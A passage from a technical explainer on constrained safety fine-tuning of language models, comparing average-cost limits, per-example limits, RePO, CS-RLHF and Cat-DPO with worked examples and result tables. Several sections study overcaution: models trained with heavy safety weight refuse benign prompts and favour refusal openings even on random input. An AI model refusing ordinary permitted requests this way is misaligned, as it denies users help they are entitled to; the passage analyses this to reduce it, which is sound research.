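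As the average limit tightened in five steps, from a margin of 50 to a margin of 100, the mean of the measure fell from −59 to −155. The average example therefore met the requirement more easily. However, the mean violation over the worst 5% of examples was 112 at the loosest limit, its lowest value, and 145 at the tightest. The model satisfied the stricter average by increasing its margins on easy queries, while its failures on hard ones remained. The loss on the length objective rose from 1.7 to 40.3.

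A version with a separate constraint for each example reduced the mean violation over the worst 5% to 1.5. This overstates the improvement, because the scores in this version also covered a much narrower range, with a mean of −3.8. The mean reciprocal rank does not depend on the scale of the scores and equals 1 when the relevant passage always comes first. It was 0.74 with separate constraints and at most 0.64 with any of the average limits.

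Hounie and colleagues conclude that neither tighter average limits nor larger fixed penalties reduce large violations, but their results for fixed penalties are less clear-cut. Raising the penalty weight from 0.1 to 10 cut the mean violation over the worst 5% from 224 to 21. At that weight, the model had almost stopped favouring short passages, which was its objective. Its top three passages averaged 72 tokens, compared with 74 for a model trained on relevance alone. In theory, each average limit corresponds to some fixed weight, so a sufficiently tight limit would presumably have the same result. Tighter limits or larger penalties can therefore reduce the worst violations, but in this experiment the reduction came only with the loss of nearly all progress on the objective.

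### Tighter limits in a safety task

Tightening the average limit worked better on the second task, refusing harmful requests. Hounie and colleagues began with a 7-billion-parameter Llama model they had fine-tuned to follow instructions. They applied the refusal constraints described earlier, either on average or for each prompt, and expressed the probability of a standard refusal as an average log-probability per token. For harmful prompts, a limit of −0.32 corresponds to a typical token probability of about 73%, and −0.24 to about 79%.

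The table shows results for three average limits and a per-prompt limit. The win rate, adjusted for length, is the share of benign instructions on which a GPT-5.1 judge preferred the trained model's answer to the starting model's, so 50% means no loss of helpfulness. The refusal rate is measured on held-out BeaverTails prompts, and the last column uses the unified cost model on responses to PKU-SafeRLHF prompts.

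| Training | Win rate | Harmful prompts refused | Responses judged harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 50.0% | 0.0% | 29.9% |
| Average limit of −0.32 | 49.6% | 39.7% | 56.8% |
| Average limit of −0.28 | 44.2% | 70.0% | 88.0% |
| Average limit of −0.24 | 41.2% | 100.0% | 96.4% |
| Limit on each prompt | 45.0% | 99.8% | 96.6% |

The tightest average limit made the model refuse every held-out harmful prompt, so tightening the limit can stop safe prompts from offsetting unsafe ones. The form of the constraint probably explains why the passage-ranking task gave a different result. A log-probability cannot exceed zero, so under a limit of −0.24 no prompt can beat the limit by more than 0.24, and easy prompts can offset only small failures on other prompts. Passage scores have no upper bound, and Safe RLHF's costs have no lower bound. The safety result may therefore be weak evidence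 about the effect of tightening the limit on a learned cost.

Reaching full refusal lowered the win rate by 8.8 points with the average limit and 5.0 points with separate limits. Hounie and colleagues did not match the models on helpfulness, but two had similar win rates, 44.2% with an average limit of −0.28 and 45.0% with separate limits. Of these two, the model with separate limits refused 99.8% of harmful prompts, compared with 70.0% for the model with the average limit. The gap was smaller for the share of responses judged harmless, at 96.6% against 88.0%. The refusal count includes only responses that open with certain phrases, so it probably misses some safe answers.

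The average limit was also less reliable. In another set of results for the limit of −0.24, 78% of responses were harmless, with a spread of 30 points either way. With separate limits, 96% were harmless, with a spread of 2 points. A developer who tightened the average limit might therefore get a model as safe as the one in the table or a much less safe one.

The training prompts were also unusually clean. Hounie and colleagues used three common categories of harm and kept only examples on which every annotator agreed. They chose this data after trying a PKU-SafeRLHF dataset, where separate limits changed the model's behaviour on training prompts but hardly at all on held-out ones.

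### The cost of putting more weight on safety

Tightening an average limit raises λ, so the effects of a higher λ indicate the drawbacks of a tighter limit. Tran and colleagues varied this weight with the stepwise method, which sets the ratio β/λ directly. A smaller ratio, which puts more weight on safety, made responses to adult-content prompts much safer but often made the model less helpful on ordinary prompts. Longer training also improved safety at first, but the gains often levelled off. Combining a very small ratio with long training sometimes made the model produce corrupted text.

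Tran and colleagues deleted 577 of 26,872 preference pairs, in which MD-Judge had rated the supposedly safer response as clearly less safe. Training on the remaining pairs made the model significantly safer at the same settings but also less helpful, so the results typically fell on the same trade-off curve between safety and helpfulness as before.

Part of the lost helpfulness came from a general tendency to refuse. Tran and colleagues gave the models 500 prompts made of random tokens and compared the scores of next tokens before and after safety training. Scores rose much more for tokens that begin refusals, such as those in "I'm sorry," than for other tokens. The difference was larger when the weight on safety was higher. Removing nearly 2,000 training examples that began with such phrases did not eliminate the effect.

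They then measured this shift at each of the first 20 positions in a response and subtracted it during generation. For a model trained with β/λ = 0.025, the correction raised the win rate against the starting model from 59% to 67% while safety stayed high in every category. So a single strong weight on safety, combined with a correction for blanket refusal, improved safety in the weak categories without a separate constraint for each. The correction had less effect on models that had already lost most of their helpfulness. Some of their responses no longer opened with a refusal but were still unhelpful.

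## Penalising only the unsafe part of the cost

In the two-prompt example, tightening the limit on average cost made the model refuse more benign prompts, because a refusal lowered the average even when the answer it replaced was already safe. RePO, which Peng and colleagues presented at NeurIPS 2025, penalises only the rectified cost, max(C, 0), so replacing a safe answer with a refusal no longer lowers the penalty. Wu et al. (2025) use the same name for an unrelated method of learning from preferences.

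### Turning many constraints into one

Peng and colleagues want to enforce the every-response constraint, and they look for an average they can use in its place. One direct way to enforce the constraint would be to move the policy back to the nearest fully safe policy after each update, but this would require searching through all possible responses.

The rectified cost provides one. A response has C ≤ 0 exactly when max(C, 0) = 0. Since the rectified cost is never negative, its average can be zero only if every response that the policy can give has a rectified cost of zero. A huge number of separate constraints therefore becomes a single equation, E[max(C(x,y), 0)] = 0. Peng and colleagues attach a penalty to it:

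min over π, max over λ ≥ 0, of −E[R(x,y)] + β·KL(π ‖ π_ref) + λ·E[max(C(x,y), 0)].

Their theorem is that this problem is equivalent to maximising reward minus the KL penalty under the every-response constraint. The proof takes one policy at a time and considers the worst λ for it. If the policy can give an unsafe response, the safety penalty grows without bound as λ grows, so the policy's worst-case objective is infinite. If all its responses are safe, the safety penalty is zero for every λ, leaving only the reward and the KL penalty. Minimising over policies therefore selects the best fully safe one.

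The theorem is correct, but it has little relevance to actual language models. A neural network computes probabilities with a function that never outputs exactly zero, so every possible text keeps some probability. If even one of those texts is unsafe, no setting of the network's parameters satisfies the constraint, and every setting gets an infinitely bad score. RePO's results in practice therefore depend on how it behaves with a finite λ.

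### How RePO trains a model

Each training step begins with a batch of prompts. The current model answers them, and the reward and cost models score the answers. RePO then sorts the batch into safe responses, with C ≤ 0, and unsafe ones, with C > 0, and applies a different objective to each group:

- Safe responses: the sum of L_R
- Unsafe responses: the sum of (L_R − λ·L_C)/(1 + λ)

L_R and L_C are PPO's usual objectives for reward and cost. RePO adds the two sums, divides by the batch size and updates the model to increase the result.

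The split is necessary because PPO uses advantages rather than raw scores. An advantage is the difference between a response's score and the score predicted by a second network, the critic, so it doesn't indicate whether the response is safe. If the critic predicts a cost of −6 and a response has a cost of −4, its cost advantage is +2, and Safe RLHF pushes the model away from it even though it is safe. RePO uses only the reward for the same response.

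Very safe responses still influence training through the critic. Peng and colleagues train the cost critic on the original cost, so its predictions reflect the negative values. In the two-prompt example, suppose the model answers the harmful prompt with probability p. The expected cost is then −6 + 10p and, ignoring the KL terms, a harmful answer has an advantage of 10(1 − p). If refusals cost −20 instead of −6, the advantage is 24(1 − p). A very safe alternative therefore makes training discourage an unsafe response more strongly, whereas under an average limit it would offset that response's cost.

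After the model update, λ changes according to

λ_new = min(λ + α·(average of max(C, 0) over the batch), λ_max).

The average rectified cost is never negative, so λ never falls. It keeps growing while the model still gives unsafe responses, until it reaches the cap λ_max. Peng and colleagues added the cap because a fast-growing λ is hard to control. For Alpaca-7B, they kept λ between 1 and 15 with a learning rate α of 0.1. Starting from 1, λ reaches the cap once the batch averages add up to 140. Before this training, Alpaca-7B has an average cost of 6.24 on the test prompts, and its average rectified cost must be at least as high. If the training prompts were similar and the violations stayed at that level, λ would reach the cap in about 22 updates. Violations shrink during training, so it would take longer in practice. Once λ reaches the cap, RePO uses a fixed penalty.

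Dividing the unsafe group's objective by 1 + λ also limits the effect of a large λ. At λ = 1, an unsafe response's reward and cost each have a weight of 50%. The cost's weight rises to 94% at λ = 15 and 99% at λ = 80, the cap for a second model. Raising λ above 1 therefore mostly removes the reward for unsafe responses, and can at most double the weight on their cost. Safe responses keep a reward weight of 100% at every λ.

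The balance between making safe responses more helpful and unsafe ones rarer depends heavily on two other settings, which scale the reward and cost signals. Peng and colleagues set these to 0.1 and 1 for Alpaca-7B, so the cost signal on unsafe responses can count for at most ten times as much as the reward signal on safe ones, and at most twenty times as much for the second model. The theorem lets λ grow without limit, but the implemented objective caps the penalty at a fixed level.

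### Why no finite multiplier is enough

The guarantee behind Safe RLHF's multiplier requires Slater's condition, which means that at least one policy must satisfy the constraint with some margin. Such a policy is easy to find when the limit is on average cost.

No policy can satisfy the rectified constraint with slack, because the average of max(C, 0) would have to be below zero and max(C, 0) is never negative. Peng and colleagues mention that Slater's condition may fail under strict constraints and give this as one motivation for RePO, but rectification guarantees that it fails. This is why they call λ a penalty that only rises, rather than a Lagrange multiplier.

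Without the condition, the penalty method loses a guarantee, but it may still be useful. In the running example, answering the harmful prompt has a reward of 2 and a cost of +4, and β is 1. The best fully safe policy always refuses, with an objective of −0.693, which is the KL penalty for never answering when the reference model answers half the time. With a penalty λ, the log-odds of answering are 2 − 4λ, and the best penalised objective is −0.566 at λ = 1 and −0.691 at λ = 2. It approaches −0.693 as λ grows but never reaches it, because the probability of answering never becomes exactly zero.

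The KL penalty causes this. Without it, any λ above 0.5 would make answering worse than refusing, and the best policy would never answer. With it, the marginal penalty for removing unsafe responses grows as they become rarer. Reducing harmful answers to 5% requires λ = 1.24, and each further tenfold reduction adds about 0.58. Unlike an ordinary multiplier, λ therefore never settles at a finite value. It makes sense that λ only rises in RePO and that Peng and colleagues had to choose where to stop it.

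### What a finite penalty guarantees

Suppose that training finds the best policy for some fixed λ, and that this policy has an average rectified cost of ε. As with a single multiplier on the ordinary average, no other policy with an average rectified cost of ε or less can have a higher reward after subtracting the KL penalty. A finite penalty is therefore equivalent to a limit:

E[max(C(x,y), 0)] ≤ ε.

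This is still an average over all prompts and responses, but safe responses can't push it below zero. Markov's inequality then gives a bound for any positive threshold t:

P(C ≥ t) ≤ ε/t.

In the running example, the model answers the harmful prompt 5% of the time when λ = 1.24, and ε is 0.1. With this ε, at most 2.5% of responses can have a cost of 4 or more, and at most 1% can have a cost of 10 or more. Unlike the corresponding bound for an ordinary average cost, this one doesn't require a limit on how negative a cost can be.

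The bound is weak for small violations. Once t falls below ε, ε/t exceeds 1 and the bound no longer limits how often violations of that size occur. If every response had a cost of 0.1, all of them would be unsafe by the cost model's standard, but the average would be only 0.1. The rectified penalty limits the total amount of harm, while the safety rate measures how often responses are unsafe, and a model can improve one much faster than the other.

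Violations can also be concentrated on particular types of prompt. If a type makes up a share q of prompts, its average rectified cost can be as high as ε/q. With ε at 0.1, a type that accounts for 1% of prompts could have an average of 10, which means a seriously harmful answer nearly every time.

The penalty tends to leave the most rewarding violations in place. Suppose a second harmful prompt also has a cost of +4 for answering, but the harmful answer has a reward of 8 instead of 2. At λ = 1.24, the log-odds of answering are 8 − 4.94, or about 3.06, so the model answers this prompt 95% of the time. The penalty that nearly eliminates harmful answers to the first prompt has little effect on this one. A similar problem arises when the reference model hardly ever refuses a prompt. If it gives the harmful answer to the first prompt 99.9% of the time, a model trained with the same λ still gives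 it 98% of the time. Raising λ would reduce these violations, but the larger weight would apply to every prompt, including those where a much smaller one would do.

### Results on two small models

In the February 2025 revision of their paper, Peng and colleagues compared RePO with Safe RLHF and with SACPO, the stepwise method of Wachi and colleagues. They started from Alpaca-7B and Llama3.2-3B, a smaller model that they first fine-tuned to follow instructions. The cost model from Safe RLHF, which had also supplied RePO's training signal, scored responses to the PKU-SafeRLHF test prompts. GPT-4o rated the safety of responses to a separate set of prompts on a scale of 0 to 10, and a score above 5 counted as safe.

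| Starting model | Training | Change in average reward | Average cost | Safe, by cost model | Safe, by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | None | – | 6.24 | 43.99% | 23.74% |
| Alpaca-7B | Safe RLHF | −0.71 | −12.50 | 90.58% | 51.16% |
| Alpaca-7B | SACPO | −0.19 | −8.32 | 80.72% | 59.50% |
| Alpaca-7B | RePO | +1.01 | −13.85 | 96.08% | 72.03% |
| Llama3.2-3B | None | – | 7.51 | 41.59% | 21.98% |
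| Llama3.2-3B | Safe RLHF | −1.20 | −6.92 | 76.74% | 45.91% |
| Llama3.2-3B | SACPO | +2.90 | 4.12 | 53.73% | 24.95% |
| Llama3.2-3B | RePO | +0.16 | −12.43 | 91.46% | 68.60% |

RePO has the highest safety rate in every comparison. On Alpaca-7B its average cost is close to that of Safe RLHF, but only 3.9% of its responses are unsafe, compared with 9.4% for Safe RLHF. This is what one would expect if rectification directs training at unsafe responses. RePO also has the lowest average cost, even though it gives no credit for going below zero. This is probably because the responses that replace unsafe ones are often refusals or warnings, which this cost model scores far below zero.

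The improvement in reward is weaker evidence, because training used the same reward model that measured it and all the test prompts come from safety datasets. A model that had begun to refuse ordinary requests could do well on these tests, so they don't show whether RePO increases over-refusal.

GPT-4o also compared pairs of responses, with instructions to prioritise harmlessness but also consider helpfulness and detail. On PKU-SafeRLHF prompts, it preferred RePO to Safe RLHF 63% of the time for Alpaca-7B and preferred Safe RLHF 18% of the time. For Llama3.2-3B, each method won 42% of the time, even though GPT-4o judged 86% of RePO's responses safe and only 73% of Safe RLHF's. Since GPT-4o was told to prioritise harmlessness, the tie suggests that Safe RLHF's answers were better in other respects, though 100 prompts provide only weak evidence.

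### Why the two judges disagree

For RePO on Alpaca-7B, the safety rate is 96.08% according to the cost model but 72.03% according to GPT-4o. Most of this gap comes from the choice of prompts, so it is not strong evidence that RePO learned to exploit its cost model. The cost model's figure covers the full PKU-SafeRLHF test set, while GPT-4o judged responses to just over 500 prompts, only 100 of which came from that set. GPT-4o rated 94% of RePO's responses to those 100 prompts safe, compared with about 67% of its responses to the other 400 or so.

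The other prompts came from four datasets that test different kinds of harm. RePO's safety rate was 84.7% on malicious instructions, 67.5% on controversial topics and 66.7% on hateful speech, but only 49% on physical safety. The physical safety prompts ask the model to go along with a dangerous premise, for example by giving a reason why holding soda in your mouth for an hour removes plaque. Safe RLHF scored 22% on this set and SACPO 33%, both lower than RePO. SACPO did better than RePO on the 40 controversial prompts, at 80.5%.

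Peng and colleagues didn't use the cost model to evaluate these four datasets because they doubted its accuracy on such different prompts. The same doubt applies to training, because rectification penalises only responses that the cost model scores above zero and so doesn't protect against kinds of harm the model misses. The safety rates on familiar prompts show how well RePO enforces its constraint, while the lower rates elsewhere show how much the constraint leaves out of what people consider unsafe.

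### Does the comparison isolate rectification?

As in the training runs described earlier, RePO and Safe RLHF differ in more than rectification, so the results table can't isolate its effect. For Alpaca-7B, other teams trained and released both baseline models. The Safe RLHF model comes from the first of the three rounds that Dai and colleagues ran, so RePO's advantage over it doesn't establish that RePO outperforms the full Safe RLHF procedure.

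The Llama3.2-3B comparison is fairer because Peng and colleagues trained all the models themselves. They used the same reward and cost models for RePO and Safe RLHF, with the same range and learning rate for λ. But RePO's learning rate for the language model was 7.5 × 10⁻⁶, 2.5 times Safe RLHF's, and its reward signal was scaled down to a twentieth. A higher learning rate allows larger changes in a single pass through the data, and a smaller reward signal gives the cost more relative weight. Either could produce a safer model without any rectification. SACPO barely improved on the starting model's safety, probably more because of its settings, which Wachi and colleagues had chosen for Alpaca-7B, than because of the method.

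Neither comparison isolates the effect of rectification. That would require training the same model with the same scales, learning rates and penalty schedule, and changing only whether safe responses receive credit for negative costs. Rectification probably helps, given these results and the training runs in which Safe RLHF failed to improve a model that already met its limit, but the evidence doesn't establish how much of the 15-point gap on Llama3.2-3B it accounts for.

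### Rectifying the average instead

Pandit and colleagues also use a rectified penalty in their method, Certifiable Safe RLHF (CS-RLHF), but they apply it to the average cost:

maximise E[R(x,y)] − λ·max(E[C(x,y)] − d, 0),

where d is the limit on the average and λ is fixed. In training, they compute the average cost of each batch. If it exceeds d, the cost objective enters the update with its full weight λ, for safe and unsafe responses alike. If it doesn't, the cost has no effect. They chose a fixed penalty to avoid adjusting a multiplier during training, which they argue is unstable and guarantees safety only on average over the course of training.

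They prove that if the reward is at most R_max in absolute value and λ is at least R_max/ε, the best policy under the penalised objective exceeds the limit by at most ε, and its reward is at least as high as that of the best policy that meets the limit. A policy that exceeded the limit by more than ε would have a penalty above λε ≥ R_max, so its penalised reward would be negative. A policy that meets the limit has no penalty, so it does better as long as its reward isn't negative. If rewards can be negative, λ must be at least 2R_max/ε.

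Pandit and colleagues used λ = 20, so the guaranteed ε is R_max/20. Their costs lie between 0 and 1, which means the guarantee is empty if rewards can reach 20 and fairly loose if they can reach 5. They note that their algorithm doesn't use R_max and that a moderate λ works well in practice. When they set λ to 30, all responses to ordinary and jailbreak prompts fell in the safe region, but many became much less helpful. With λ varying between 3 and 10, many responses to jailbreak prompts stayed unsafe.

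In theory this objective gives the same policy as Safe RLHF. A limit on average cost has a finite best multiplier, and any fixed penalty larger than that multiplier produces the policy that satisfies the limit exactly. In the two-prompt example with an average limit of −5.02, the best multiplier is 0.494. Under the CS-RLHF objective, any λ above 0.494 gives the policy that Safe RLHF would find, including its extra refusals of benign prompts. Rectifying the average therefore removes the need to search for λ but doesn't remove safety compensation. Rectifying each response does remove it, but the penalty is then never exact.

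The bounded cost limits the damage in CS-RLHF because a safe response can earn a credit of at most d, so the benefit depends on d. Pandit and colleagues list values of −0.4 and −0.5. Taken literally, these limits would keep the penalty on permanently, because the cost is never negative, and the method would reduce to a fixed weighting of reward and cost. They may instead have followed the sign convention of Dai and colleagues, which would make the limits 0.4 and 0.5, but limits that high permit a lot of harm. If the costs in the two-prompt example are probabilities of harm, the model trained on reward alone has an average cost of 0.44 while answering the harmful prompt 88% of the time. A limit of 0.5 would leave that model unchanged, and a limit of 0.4 would still let it answer the harmful prompt about 80% of the time.

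### Is enforcement on every response brittle?

Pandit and colleagues decided against enforcing safety on each sample, arguing that it would require a worst-case constraint over all possible responses and lead to "brittle max-violation optimization." The concern is reasonable for an objective that actually depends on the maximum. Samples provide little information about the worst response a model could give, and a small change to the model can replace one worst response with a completely different one, so successive updates may push the model in unrelated directions.

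RePO averages the rectified costs, so if 40 responses in a batch of 128 are unsafe, all 40 contribute to the update in proportion to their advantages. This average is as easy to estimate from samples as an ordinary average cost. RePO would enforce the constraint on every response only as λ goes to infinity, and λ is capped. The method is still somewhat brittle, because a safe response that the cost model wrongly scores above zero receives a penalty that nothing offsets.

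The experiments in the CS-RLHF paper help show how much a better cost model contributes compared with a different objective. Pandit and colleagues trained models with each combination of cost model and objective. Human evaluators judged the responses to prompts from the team's own dataset and to 200 prompts from JailbreakBench, a public collection of harmful requests. WildGuard, an independent safety classifier, also judged the JailbreakBench responses.

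| Cost model | Objective | Safe on own prompts, by humans | Safe on JailbreakBench, by humans | Safe on JailbreakBench, by WildGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | Safe RLHF | 64.0% | 57.0% | 53.0% |
| Safe RLHF | CS-RLHF | 70.3% | 67.5% | 63.5% |
| CS-RLHF | Safe RLHF | 75.3% | 71.0% | 68.0% |
| CS-RLHF | CS-RLHF | 93.6% | 91.5% | 93.5% |

Changing only the objective improved the human safety rate by 6.3 points on the team's own prompts and 10.5 points on JailbreakBench, while changing only the cost model improved it by 11.3 and 14 points. Changing both improved it by more than the two separate gains combined, possibly because a fixed weight of 20 suits costs between 0 and 1, whereas Safe RLHF's adjustable multiplier was designed for costs that range much more widely. None of the four models used a penalty on each response, so the table doesn't show whether CS-RLHF was right to avoid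 one.

Pandit and colleagues do penalise individual responses in another part of their method. When the trained model answers a prompt, it can generate N candidates, and a selection rule picks the one with the highest value of

R(x,y) − λ·max(C(x,y) − d, 0).

They replace the rectified average with the average of the rectified costs because the average over all possible responses isn't available at this point. Because the rectifier is convex, Jensen's inequality implies that the replacement is never smaller than the original, and they describe it as the more conservative choice. If at least one candidate meets the limit and λ is at least R_max/ε, the selected response exceeds the limit by at most ε, subject to the same caveat about negative rewards. The guarantee covers one response to one prompt, but it relies on the cost model's scores.

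They tested the rule on 80 prompts with 10 candidates each. A human expert judged 76 of the selected CS-RLHF responses safe (95%), compared with 49 for Safe RLHF (61%). With a single response per prompt, on another sample from the same dataset, the two methods had achieved similar rates of 93.6% and 64.0%. Nearly all of the difference between the methods therefore came from training, and selecting among ten candidates added little.

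## Separate multipliers for harm categories and single examples

RePO gives every prompt the same λ, so it leaves the most rewarding violations in place. The exact solution avoids this with a separate multiplier λ(x) for each prompt. Developers can't fit a multiplier for every prompt users might send, but they can fit one for each category of harm or each training example.

### One limit for each category

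With a limit of zero on every category, the expected-cost problem becomes

maximise E[R(x,y)] − β·KL(π ‖ π_ref) subject to E[C(x,y) | x in category k] ≤ 0 for every category k.

Each category has its own multiplier λ_k, and responses to its prompts receive the combined score R − λ_k·C. Safe answers about theft then can't offset unsafe answers about adult content, the category where Tran and colleagues found most of the models they tested to be weak. The number of multipliers stays small. For example, the categories that Ji and colleagues used to label PKU-SafeRLHF would need 19.

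Prompts within a category can still offset each other. Suppose the harmful prompt in the running example shares a category with the more tempting one from the previous section, whose harmful answer has a reward of 8 instead of 2. On both prompts, refusing has a cost of −6 and answering has a cost of +4. The multiplier settles at 0.33, where the model answers the first prompt 21% of the time and the second 99% of the time. The category's average cost is zero, so it meets the limit. A separate limit on each prompt would hold the answer rate to 60% on both.

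Yang, Nian and colleagues (2026), in *Cat-DPO*, build category limits into direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. DPO starts from the exact solution for reward alone. Solving that formula for the reward gives

R(x,y) = β·ln(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β·ln Z.

The last term is the same for every response to a prompt, so it cancels in the Bradley–Terry formula. For a safe response y_s and an unsafe response y_u to the same prompt, the reward gap that the model's own probabilities imply is

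G = β·ln(π(y_s|x)/π_ref(y_s|x)) − β·ln(π(y_u|x)/π_ref(y_u|x)),

and training minimises −ln σ(G).

A safety margin Δ changes this loss to −ln σ(G − Δ). The size of the loss's gradient with respect to G is then proportional to σ(Δ − G). When G is 3, the gradient is 5% of its maximum size with no margin and 88% with a margin of 5, so the margin makes training keep increasing G until it is well above Δ. SafeDPO, the method of Kim and colleagues, uses one fixed margin for all pairs that contain a safe and an unsafe response. According to *BSO* (2026), a later paper on safety alignment, this margin is a heuristic addition that does not follow from SafeDPO's objective.

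Cat-DPO has a separate margin for each harm category, which tightens during training while the model still gives unsafe responses in that category and relaxes once the model improves. Safe RLHF adjusts λ in a similar way, but in response to one average over all prompts. Relaxing the margin matters for helpfulness because it reduces the safety pressure on categories that the model already handles well.

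If Cat-DPO's margin enters the loss the same way as SafeDPO's, it resembles the multiplier of a chance constraint. If training stops when a pair's gap equals its category's margin Δ_k, the odds of the unsafe response against the safe one fall by a factor of exp(Δ_k/β) relative to the reference model, regardless of how severe the unsafe response is. For example, with β = 1 and a reference model that answers the harmful prompt half the time, a gap of 2.94 reduces harmful answers to 5%.

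Yang and colleagues compared Cat-DPO with six preference-learning methods on two language models. They report that Cat-DPO gave better helpfulness and harmlessness overall, less variation in safety between categories, and a smaller gap between the best and worst categories. A decline in the best category could also narrow the gap, but the overall gain in harmlessness makes that unlikely to be the whole explanation.

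The gain in both averages is more surprising. In theory, a single λ already achieves the highest reward, after subtracting the KL penalty, for a given average cost, so using a separate λ for each category can't improve that trade-off. The improvement may come from scoring harmlessness on a different scale from the one the other methods optimise, or from weaknesses in those methods.

Category limits also depend on well-drawn categories. If adult content shared a category with several kinds of harm that the model handles safely, the category could meet its limit on average despite failures on adult content. But finer categories leave fewer prompts in each. A batch of 128 prompts spread evenly over 19 categories has about seven per category, which is a noisy basis for adjusting a margin.

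### One limit for each training example

Hounie and colleagues do without categories and constrain each example. For safety, their problem is

minimise E[KL(π(y_h|x_h) ‖ π_ref(y_h|x_h))]

subject to π(y_r|x) ≥ ε_U for every unsafe prompt x, and π(y_r|x) ≤ ε_H for every benign prompt x.

Here y_h is a helpful answer to an ordinary instruction x_h, y_r is a standard refusal, and the reference model is helpful but unsafe. The objective keeps the trained model close to the reference model on ordinary instructions. The constraints must hold "almost everywhere," which means that the prompts violating them have total probability zero. In a finite training set, the constraints must hold for every example.

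The method needs only ordinary instructions with good answers and unsafe prompts paired with refusals. It does not need a reward model, cost model or preference pairs. But its constraint on unsafe prompts is narrower than a limit on unsafe responses, because it only sets a minimum probability for one particular refusal. This minimum applies to the average log-probability per token, so a value of −0.24 guarantees a specific ten-token refusal a probability of only about 9%, and the constraint does not restrict how the other 91% is distributed. The refusal rates in the experiment were much higher, presumably because training also made other refusals more likely.

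The Lagrangian for this problem gives every example its own multiplier:

E[ℓ₀ + λ(x,y)·(ℓ − ε)],

where ℓ₀ is the objective's loss on an example, ℓ is its constraint loss and ε is the limit. If the limit applied only to the average of ℓ, the function λ(x,y) would reduce to a single number, and a fixed penalty sets that number in advance. With N training examples, the method instead stores N multipliers.

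### Why the penalty has a squared term

The Lagrangian method works reliably when the problem is convex. In that case, for any two models there is a third that at least matches their average performance on both the objective and the constraint. This is not guaranteed for neural networks, because averaging the parameters of two networks can produce a network that is worse than either.

A small example shows what goes wrong. Suppose training can reach only three models:

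| Model | Objective loss | Amount over the limit | Score with λ = 5 | Score with λ = 5 and a squared term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | +1 | 5 | 7 |
| B | 6 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| C | 10 | −1 | 5 | 7 |

Model B has the lowest loss of the two models that meet the limit, so it is the right choice. But B never has the best ordinary Lagrangian score, which is the loss plus λ times the amount over the limit. Below λ = 5 the best score is A's, which is unsafe, and above λ = 5 it is C's, which is needlessly cautious. A multiplier that adjusts itself would therefore swing training between A and C. The average of A and C meets the limit with a loss of 5, and in a convex problem some model would do at least that well.

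An augmented Lagrangian adds a term that grows with the square of the violation. Let v = ℓ − ε be the amount by which an example exceeds its limit. Its penalty becomes

α·max(v + λ/(2α), 0)² − λ²/(4α),

where α now stands for the strength of the squared term. Multiplying this out gives λv + αv² as long as v is at least −λ/(2α), and a constant −λ²/(4α) below that point. With α = 2, the squared term adds 2 to the scores of A and C, and B becomes the best model.

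The formula also limits safety compensation. An example that is safer than its limit requires can offset violations by other examples by at most λ²/(4α), and not at all if its multiplier is zero. At λ = 0 the penalty is α·max(v, 0)², a squared version of RePO's rectified cost.

Under mild conditions, the augmented problem has the same optimal value as the original one, even for a non-convex network. The objective must be bounded below, the parameters must stay within a closed and bounded set, and the losses must be bounded and continuous in the parameters. A strict limit on every example also requires an assumption about the set of models that meet all the limits, in place of Slater's condition. The relaxed version, described below, does not need this assumption. In both cases, the result assumes that training finds the best network for each setting of the multipliers. Hounie and colleagues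 instead take one gradient step for each update of the multipliers, and convergence then requires the remaining error to shrink over time.

### How much the separate multipliers contribute

After each visit to an example, its multiplier λ changes by a step size times v, the amount by which the example exceeds its limit. The multiplier falls if the example is below its limit. In the next update, the weight on the example's constraint is λ + 2αv, or zero if that is negative. Separate multipliers add little overhead, since each example needs one stored number. On the passage-ranking task, an epoch took 910 seconds on average with separate multipliers and 939 seconds with an average limit.

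In the safety task, most of the pressure to reduce violations seems to come from the squared penalty on each example, and very little from the learned multipliers. Hounie and colleagues used α = 1,000, a step size of 1 and ten passes through the data, so each multiplier changes about ten times. If an example were 0.1 over its limit on every visit, its multiplier would add only 1 to this pressure after ten visits, while the squared term would add 200 from the first visit.

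An experiment on the ranking task supports the same conclusion. With ordinary multipliers, cutting the step size from 1 to 0.001 reduced the mean reciprocal rank from 0.71 to 0.49, presumably because the multipliers hardly moved from their starting values. With the squared term, the mean reciprocal rank stayed between 0.72 and 0.74 for step sizes from 0.001 to 0.1. The multipliers would have moved just as little at a step size of 0.001, so the squared term must have enforced the constraints almost alone. The two versions differed less at their best settings, where the mean violation over the worst 5% of examples was 2.50 with the squared term and 3.54 without it.

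If this reading is right, the comparison between average and separate limits mostly tests whether to average violations before or after squaring them. The average version squares the mean violation, so easy examples can cancel hard ones. The version with separate limits squares each example's violation and then averages. Peng and colleagues and Pandit and colleagues likewise differ on whether to rectify before or after averaging, and the safety results support penalising before averaging.

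### Paying to relax a constraint

A limit on every example can be too strict, because some examples are mislabeled and others conflict with the objective so strongly that meeting the limit on them would damage the model. A common remedy is to require the limit to hold only with high probability, for instance on 95% of prompts.

Hounie and colleagues object that a limit on the share of failures ignores the size of violations. Once an example counts as a failure, there is no incentive to keep the violation small, so the easiest way to meet a 5% limit is to give up completely on the hardest 5% of prompts.

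Their alternative gives each example an allowance u(x,y) ≥ 0 and charges for it:

minimise E[ℓ₀] + β·E[u²] subject to ℓ ≤ ε + u for every example.

Here β sets the penalty for relaxing the constraints and is unrelated to the KL penalty. At β = 20, an allowance of 0.1 adds a penalty of 0.2 and an allowance of 2 adds 80, so a large violation is penalised far more than many small ones. As β grows, the allowances shrink towards zero and the problem approaches the strict version. The best allowance u for each example can be computed from its violation and its multiplier, so training does not have to learn u separately. Substituting this value back gives the same augmented Lagrangian, but with a weaker squared term of strength αβ/(α + β) and a small penalty on large multipliers. That penalty stops the multipliers from growing indefinitely on examples the model cannot satisfy.

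With α = 1,000, the strength falls to 19.6 at β = 20 and to 5.0 at β = 5. Relaxing the constraint in the safety task therefore amounts to dividing the penalty on each example by about 50 or 200.

Soft-margin support vector machines, classifiers from the 1990s, use the same idea. The original support vector machine required a boundary that separated every training example correctly with a margin, which is impossible when the classes overlap. The soft-margin version lets an example fall short of the margin by u and adds γu to the objective, where γ is a fixed weight. RePO's penalty at its cap has the same linear form, with the rectified cost in place of u.

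Squaring the allowance in the penalty changes which examples receive one. A linear penalty grows at the same rate from the start, so most examples get no allowance and a few outliers get a lot. A squared penalty barely grows at first, so every example whose constraint restricts the model gets some allowance, with u equal to λ/(2β) at the optimum of the relaxed problem. A squared penalty is therefore good at preventing extreme violations but poor at keeping a limit intact for ordinary examples.

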